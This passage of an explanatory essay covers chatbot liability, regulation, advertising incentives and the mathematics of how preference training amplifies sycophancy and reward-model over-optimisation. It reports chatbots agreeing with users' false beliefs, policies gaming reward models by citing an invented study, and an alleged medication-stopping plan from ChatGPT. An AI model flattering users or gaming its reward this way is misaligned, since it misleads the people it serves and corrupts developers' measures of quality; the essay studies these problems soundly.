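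OpenAI argued in a Florida case about a mass shooting that ChatGPT can't be considered a product at all, Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If courts agree, plaintiffs will lose product liability, the legal theory that most clearly sets developers apart from publishers.

Social media companies have fared worse so far, despite Section 230's protection. Plaintiffs have avoided it by suing over features such as autoplay and infinite scroll rather than particular posts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Both have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion in settlements with nearly every US state and territory, and to change Instagram and Facebook. At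 the end of October it settled with the last teenager suing it in the second Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Thousands of similar cases are pending.

These cases weaken the idea that the law restrains chatbot developers but not attention markets. The law has long left newspapers mostly free to compete for attention, and for years it did the same for platforms. But by late 2026, Meta had paid or promised far more over design meant to capture attention than any chatbot developer was publicly known to have paid over what a chatbot told its users.

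### Regulators and new statutes

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act without waiting for an injured user. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they make money from engagement. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. That investigation covers AI safety more broadly, and the agency has not announced any findings on engagement.

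Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. An earlier draft would also have restricted unpredictable rewards designed to increase engagement, but legislators removed this restriction. The final law therefore addresses some effects of the attention incentive but not the incentive itself.

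The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Injured people don't have to prove carelessness, and they can claim for medically recognised psychological harm. If a developer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, a court can presume that the product was defective.

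The directive still doesn't treat information as a product, so it wouldn't cover a newspaper's bad advice about horseradish. A chatbot is harder to classify because its software is a product but its answers are information. A court could treat a dangerous answer as evidence that the software is defective or, as developers will probably argue, as bad information like the newspaper's.

### From a lawsuit to the reward

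Reputation and liability affect a policy only when someone at the company responds to the threat with a decision about training or release. Neither is part of the calculation that updates the policy's parameters. A lawsuit over an answer doesn't lower the answer's score, and the developer's bankruptcy doesn't reduce the policy's reward.

One such decision is what to put in a model's written rules. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a case in which the plaintiffs use those rules against OpenAI. Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her medicine. OpenAI's public rulebook, the Model Spec, bars the model from reproducing copyrighted text even if users ask it to, while its guidance on medical advice has less authority. The family's lawyers argue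 that OpenAI knew how to set a hard limit and should have set one here. The allegations are unproven. OpenAI calls the death heartbreaking and notes that it has since discontinued the model.

Companies can also change the training itself. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced that it had worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve how ChatGPT's default model responded to people in distress. It also said it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard tests before release. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused either change. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors, by contrast, changed who could use the product but left the model as it was and needed no change to the reward.

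A developer could put a price on legal risk and subtract it from the reward. Suppose one in 100 million answers of a certain kind leads to a $6 million payment, the size of the Los Angeles award. The expected cost is 6 cents per answer, 12 times what a newspaper earns from showing one advert at $5 per thousand views. The legal cost of even a very rare tragedy could therefore outweigh the income from keeping people in conversation.

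By the same calculation, ordinary sycophancy creates almost no liability. Users don't win damages when a chatbot talks them out of apologising, and the loss of information in Serra-Garcia's experiment would not support a claim either. Liability restrains a developer only when a plaintiff can trace severe harm to particular answers, so it doesn't deter most of the faults that attention markets are known for.

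Newspapers pass on legal risk in a similar way. A lawyer reads a risky story before it appears, the editor tells the writer to cut a paragraph, and the writer's fee stays the same. A freelancer on a flat fee with no byline is almost as sheltered from that risk as the policy. But most writers also carry some of the risk. A plaintiff can sue them by name, and a reporter who invents a quotation may never work as a reporter again. Writers who know this can be careful before an editor says anything, while a policy will be careful only if training has made it so.

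The developer is less likely than an editor to catch an individual mistake, because no employee reads each answer before the user does. It relies on automatic filters, written rules and tests on samples. But once it finds a fault, it can change every future answer with one update, while an editor has to persuade each writer separately.

Reputation and liability therefore act through management in much the same way at a newspaper and at a developer. The difference is that a newspaper's managers direct people who have something to lose, while the policy a developer trains has nothing to lose.

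Legal delay is a problem for both outlets and developers, and it may be worse for developers because models change quickly. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when the coordinated cases about that model were just starting. A verdict will come too late to change how OpenAI trained that model, though it could still affect how companies train later ones. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring tests for sycophancy before release, which would act sooner than a lawsuit and not need an injured plaintiff.

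### Adverts in chatbots

The commercial pressure that reputation and liability must counter depends on how a developer earns its money. In a hypothetical example, a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs the developer 1 cent to answer. If the subscriber goes from 300 messages a month to 600, the developer's margin falls from $17 to $14. If the user instead pays nothing and sees adverts that bring in 2 cents per message, the same increase raises the margin from $3 to $6. Subscriptions remove the payment for each extra message, but the developer still has an incentive to hold attention, because a subscriber who hardly uses a chatbot may cancel.

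OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts in the United States on the free version of ChatGPT and its cheapest subscription, and began in February. It promised to label adverts, keep them separate from answers, and not let them influence what ChatGPT says. It also said it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. In 2025 it had said it wanted people to leave once they had done what they came to do, and had added reminders to take a break during long sessions.

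Anthropic responded in February 2026 by promising to keep Claude free of adverts. It argued that even adverts kept separate from the answers would give it a reason to make conversations longer or more frequent, when the most helpful conversation might be a short one. Meta, by contrast, has since December 2025 used people's conversations with its AI assistant, in most countries, to help choose the adverts and posts they see on its other apps. It also openly trained its social characters for engagement, as Nie and colleagues describe.

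OpenAI's promise about influence addresses the most obvious danger, that a chatbot will recommend a mattress because the mattress company paid. OpenAI could keep that promise and still earn more from adverts when conversations run longer. Its promise about time spent addresses that incentive, but outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI is keeping it, because the company doesn't publish the rewards it uses in training.

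The teasers appeared in March 2026, only weeks after the adverts began. There is no evidence that the two were connected, but a company that measured success only by whether people got what they came for would have had little reason to use teasers.

Public promises do create grounds for legal claims if a company breaks them. A company that trains a chatbot for engagement may face claims over the harm that follows. If it had promised not to, it may also have deceived its customers, which is illegal under American consumer law even if no one was injured. The state attorneys general are already making a related argument about OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT is safe. If OpenAI has to hand over internal documents in one of those cases, the documents may show what it rewarded in training.

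## Does training push harder than a writer's incentives do?

A developer's choice of reward determines which way training pushes a policy, but not how far. Serra-Garcia found that freelancers writing for clicks included about one-seventh fewer accurate units of information. That figure comes from one group of writers, a $5 tip and one set of instructions, so training a model for clicks could cause a much smaller or much larger loss.

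### A model asked for clicks

The closest evidence comes from the same study, in which Serra-Garcia had GPT-3.5 write 360 summaries in early 2023, 15 for each of the eight scientific studies under each of three goals. The model received the same material as the freelancers and a one-line request for a headline and three sentences. Depending on the goal, the request asked for text that was informative, that would make readers want to read more, or that people would share on social media.

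| Measure | Author | Information goal | Change for clicks | Change for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate units per summary | Freelancers | 4.3 | −0.61 | −0.82 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| New units per summary | Freelancers | 0.84 | +0.62 | +0.87 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 0.08 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Readers' correct answers | Freelancers | 57% | −5.5 points | −6.8 points |
| | GPT-3.5 | 68% | −1.6 points | −4.7 points |
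| Readers who asked for more | Freelancers | 20% | +5 points | +4 points |
| | GPT-3.5 | 17% | +5 points | +3 points |

For GPT-3.5, the effects on accuracy and knowledge are in the same direction as for the freelancers but smaller. Some could be due to chance, including the 1.6-point drop in what readers learned from its summaries written for clicks. The model stayed close to the supplied pages whatever the goal. Freelancers replaced lost facts with their own material, while GPT-3.5 mostly just wrote less. Before the experiment, Serra-Garcia asked the model what makes text interesting or shareable. It recommended a call to action, such as "learn more", but none of its summaries contained one.

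GPT-3.5 did have a larger effect than the freelancers in one test. People saw four summaries of the same study, two written to inform and two written to be shared, and picked the one they thought others would share most. They picked each of GPT-3.5's informative summaries 18% of the time and each of its summaries written to be shared 32% of the time. For the freelancers' summaries, the figures were 21% and 27%.

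When GPT-3.5 was asked to write summaries that would get clicks, readers answered 62% of the questions about who or what the researchers had studied, down from 69%, but they did no worse on questions about the main finding. The model seems to have made the summaries less informative by cutting dull details rather than by withholding the main finding.

But nobody trained GPT-3.5 for this task. Serra-Garcia gave it no feedback, and its parameters were the same for all 360 summaries. The experiment therefore shows how a model writes when someone asks it for clicks, using what it has already learned about such writing. Training can also reinforce high-scoring answers that no instruction would have suggested.

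### How far the best policy moves

With a KL penalty, training aims for the highest value of

average score − b × KL divergence from the frozen copy,

where b is the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. The best policy gives each answer the probability

P(after) = P(before) × exp(score / b) / Z,

where P(before) is the frozen copy's probability and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training never rules an answer in or out. It makes every answer more or less likely according to its score, and a small b exaggerates the differences.

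Now sort the answers into two types, such as those that agree with a user's mistake and those that correct it. Suppose all answers of one type get the same score, and agreeing answers score d points more. Dividing one type's probability by the other's removes Z and leaves

odds after = odds before × exp(d / b).

Suppose a model agrees 20% of the time, so its odds of agreeing are 0.25. Let d be 0.5, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means that raters prefer the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons. At b = 0.5, training multiplies the odds by about 2.7, to 0.68, so the model agrees 40% of the time. At b = 0.1, it multiplies them by 148, to 37, so the model agrees 97% of the time.

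| Penalty strength b | Odds multiplied by | Agreement, starting from 20% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 40% | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 75% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 97% | 60% |

A mild preference among raters can become a near-universal habit in the model, because the average score rises when the policy gives the slightly better-scoring answer every time rather than 62% of the time. Moving from 20% to 97% agreement raises the average score by 0.39. At b = 0.1 the penalty for that move is 0.15, so the move is worth making. At b = 0.5 the penalty would be 0.73, which exceeds the gain, and the best policy has a much lower agreement rate.

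The starting point matters as well. An answer that the frozen copy would never give has odds of zero, and no multiplier changes that.

The freelancers' changes can be measured on the same scale. Exclamation marks appeared in 5% of summaries written to inform and 28% of those written for attention, which multiplies the odds by 7.4, as d / b = 2 would. The share of summaries that left out the participants rose from 52% to 61% in the click group, which multiplies the odds by only 1.4, as d / b = 0.37 would. The writers evidently changed their punctuation much more readily than their choice of facts. But these figures describe how people responded to a request and a tip, so they can't be used to predict d or b for a model.

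If a developer reports only b, the strength of the penalty, readers can't tell how hard training pushes, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving b. The formula also describes the best possible policy, and real training may stop well short of it.

### When agreement scores higher

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the same best policy but drops the assumption that all answers of one type score the same. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on raters' comparisons.) Its first theorem is that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when answers showing it have a higher average exp(score / b) under the starting model than answers that don't. For a yes-or-no behaviour such as agreement, the size of the change also depends on p × (1 − p), where p is how often the starting model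 agrees. So if the starting model almost never agrees with a certain mistake, training adds little agreement unless it pushes very hard.

When training pushes only weakly toward higher scores, only average scores matter, and agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Shapira and colleagues trace this difference in average scores to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the difference equals the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement to correction.

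The average log-odds can be negative for a kind of answer that wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are gentle and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is blatant flattery and wins 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the flattery loses so heavily that the average log-odds falls slightly below zero, so very weak training would make agreement slightly rarer. At b = 0.5, however, agreement rises from 20% to 34%, because gentle agreement increases by more than flattery declines. Flattery almost disappears, so a developer who checked only for that would think the training had worked.

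Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which the user adds a wrong guess. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and thinks the answer is yes. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models then scored the answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score.

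So the reward favoured correction on most questions. Shapira and colleagues then had a different model write N answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Like training, this favours answers that score higher, but it doesn't change the model. If every agreeing answer outscored every correction, a model that agrees 20% of the time would agree 97% of the time when the best of 16 answers was kept. In the experiment, increasing N raised sycophancy on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and lowered it on the others, as the theory predicts.

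A model told to support the user probably also writes more warmly, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. Part of the measured preference for agreement could therefore be a preference for warmth. This weakens the estimate of 30% to 40%, but it doesn't affect the mathematics, which applies to anything a reward model scores highly.

### Pushing past the best point

In this account, sycophancy grows even if the reward model reproduces the raters' choices perfectly. Over-optimisation, in which the score rises while quality falls, comes instead from errors that the reward model makes but no rater would. Training that pushes hard for a high score exploits these errors.

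The odds formula shows how. Suppose the frozen copy gives three kinds of answer to the question about afternoon coffee. Plain answers make up 79.9% of the total, and both their reward model score and their true quality are 0. Careful answers make up 20%, and both numbers are 1. The remaining 0.1% cite an impressive study that doesn't exist. The reward model scores these answers 3, but their true quality is −2.

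| Penalty strength b | Average score | Average quality | Answers citing the invented study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 4.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 15% |
| 0.25 | 2.86 | −1.80 | 93% |

At first, training mostly replaces plain answers with careful ones, and quality doubles. But training multiplies the frequency of the rare fault by the largest factor, so faulty answers eventually dominate. The decline can't be detected from the average score, which rises fastest when quality is collapsing.

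Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The policies' scores from the large model rose and then fell, while their scores from the smaller models kept climbing. Increasing the size of the smaller models or training them on more comparisons delayed the decline. The KL penalty did not improve the large model's score for a policy at a given distance from its starting point, and worked much like stopping training early.

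Those policies were small by current standards, but Meta ran into the same problem with version 12 of its social characters. Shapira and colleagues leave over-optimisation out of their theory and acknowledge that it could change the effects they predict.

Serra-Garcia's freelancers never saw their results, so they could hardly have found such a rare weakness in what readers click on. Training can use an answer that appears only once in a thousand because the policy generates so many answers.

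### Was the model sycophantic already?

The formula multiplies odds that the model already has, so it doesn't explain where the initial 20% comes from. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) looked for the origin of sycophancy in SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small open models whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. The main stages are pretraining on text, supervised fine-tuning on examples of good replies, and preference training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

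Yang and colleagues gave every version three tests. In the pushback test, they asked the model 1,000 mathematical and medical questions, argued against its correct answers, sometimes with an invented citation, and counted how often it gave in. In the opinion test, users described themselves and their views before asking what the model thought, and 50% agreement would be neutral. The advice test measured how often the model validated the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted a doubtful premise. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses.

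| Test | Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
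| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. It lowered sycophancy in four others and made no difference in one, so the average change across all nine was only 0.3 points. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy far more on the advice test, by at least 27 points in all three models. The largest increase after fine-tuning was 11.7 points, for OLMo 3 on the opinion test. It came in the last stage of training, which used checkable answers, so raters' taste is not an obvious cause.

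Yang and colleagues also examined the training data. Using 450 pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, they found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguished the two, then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated it. On average, preference data scored about the same as fine-tuning data in SmolLM3, higher in OLMo 3 and lower in Tülu 3. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and each model's four highest-scoring datasets were all fine-tuning data.

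The data analysis is weaker evidence than the tests. A high score on the sycophancy direction doesn't prove that a dataset made the model sycophantic, and the top datasets were full of cheerful words like "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly measure cheerfulness. Strengthening the direction also raised OLMo 3's sycophancy score only from 27 to 28 out of 100, compared with a rise from 23 to 50 for SmolLM3. Counting examples also doesn't account for how preference training pushes the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. In all three models, the preferred answers scored higher on the sycophancy direction.

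### Do the two papers conflict?

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Shapira and colleagues explain whether a given reward will make a given model more or less sycophantic, while Yang and colleagues measure how much of the final sycophancy was present before preference training. A model can learn to agree from its training examples, and the reward can then make it agree more or less. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favour agreement on only 30% to 40% of questions, so preference training should have mixed effects when averaged over many questions, and it did.

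Percentage points also understate the effect of training on a model that already agrees most of the time. On the opinion test, preference training raised Tülu 3's agreement by 7.2 points, from 84.8% to 92.0%. That nearly halved the share of responses that didn't side with the user and doubled the odds of agreement. The same increase in odds would raise a model's agreement from 20% to 34%, a gain of 14 points.

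The two studies conflict over the popular claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues' results are evidence against it, at least for the three models they tested. Shapira and colleagues found that one model was more sycophantic after preference training than before, but a single comparison can't establish a general rule.

Raters' taste could still have entered these models earlier. Developers often use larger models to write the fine-tuning examples, and those larger models have also been through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. The preferences also don't always come from people. Tülu 3's developers reported in 2024 that GPT-4o judged which answers were better. Testing human raters' influence would require training the same starting model on different people's choices while keeping every other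 stage unchanged.

The result affects how much a better reward can achieve. Serra-Garcia assigned incentives at random, so the difference between groups measures the effect of the incentives separately from the writers' existing habits. A chatbot's sycophancy reflects its habits as well as its incentives. If much of it comes from imitating examples, a reward that is neutral about agreement will leave that part in place, just as taking away an experienced tabloid writer's click bonus wouldn't change how they had learned to write.

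### What holds writers and training back

In Serra-Garcia's experiment, writing for clicks raised a summary's chance of earning the $5 tip from 20% to 25%, which added only 25 cents to the expected pay for a job that paid about $19. Thinking of a better hook each time also takes effort. Professional pride may stop a writer from inventing a quotation even when nobody would find out, and slow, noisy feedback makes it hard to learn which tricks work.

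None of these limits applies to the policy in training. It loses nothing by writing a more agreeable answer, gets a score for every attempt, and has no professional norms beyond the habits from earlier training, so any restraint has to come from the developer.

The KL penalty is one such restraint, but it measures only how far the policy has moved from the reference model, regardless of whether the change is harmful. A policy that learns to correct users more often receives the same penalty as one that moves equally far towards flattering them. A small b allows both changes, and some recent recipes have no KL penalty at all.

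Stopping training early limits the damage if the developer knows when to stop. In the coffee example, the best point is near b = 0.7, but the developer can't find it from the reward model's score. Finding it requires a separate measure of quality, such as checks by experts who had no part in the original ratings. If raters consistently prefer agreement, there may be no good stopping point, because sycophancy can grow from the first training step and stopping early only limits it.

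Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction that subtracts points from answers that agree with a false belief. In the example with a half-point lead, subtracting 0.5 would hold agreement at its original 20%. They prove that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the corrected policy is closest to what ordinary training would have produced. But the correction requires a program that reliably detects agreement with false beliefs, and a policy trained against an unreliable detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. They have not yet tested whether the correction preserves the other benefits of training.

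Fresh ratings can correct errors specific to the reward model, such as the high score for the invented study, if the raters check the citation. But new raters who also favor agreement will reproduce that bias in every round. If the developer also replaces the frozen copy with the latest policy each time, even weak pushes compound. At d = 0.5 and b = 0.5, agreement rises from 20% to 40% in the first round, 65% in the second and 83% in the third.
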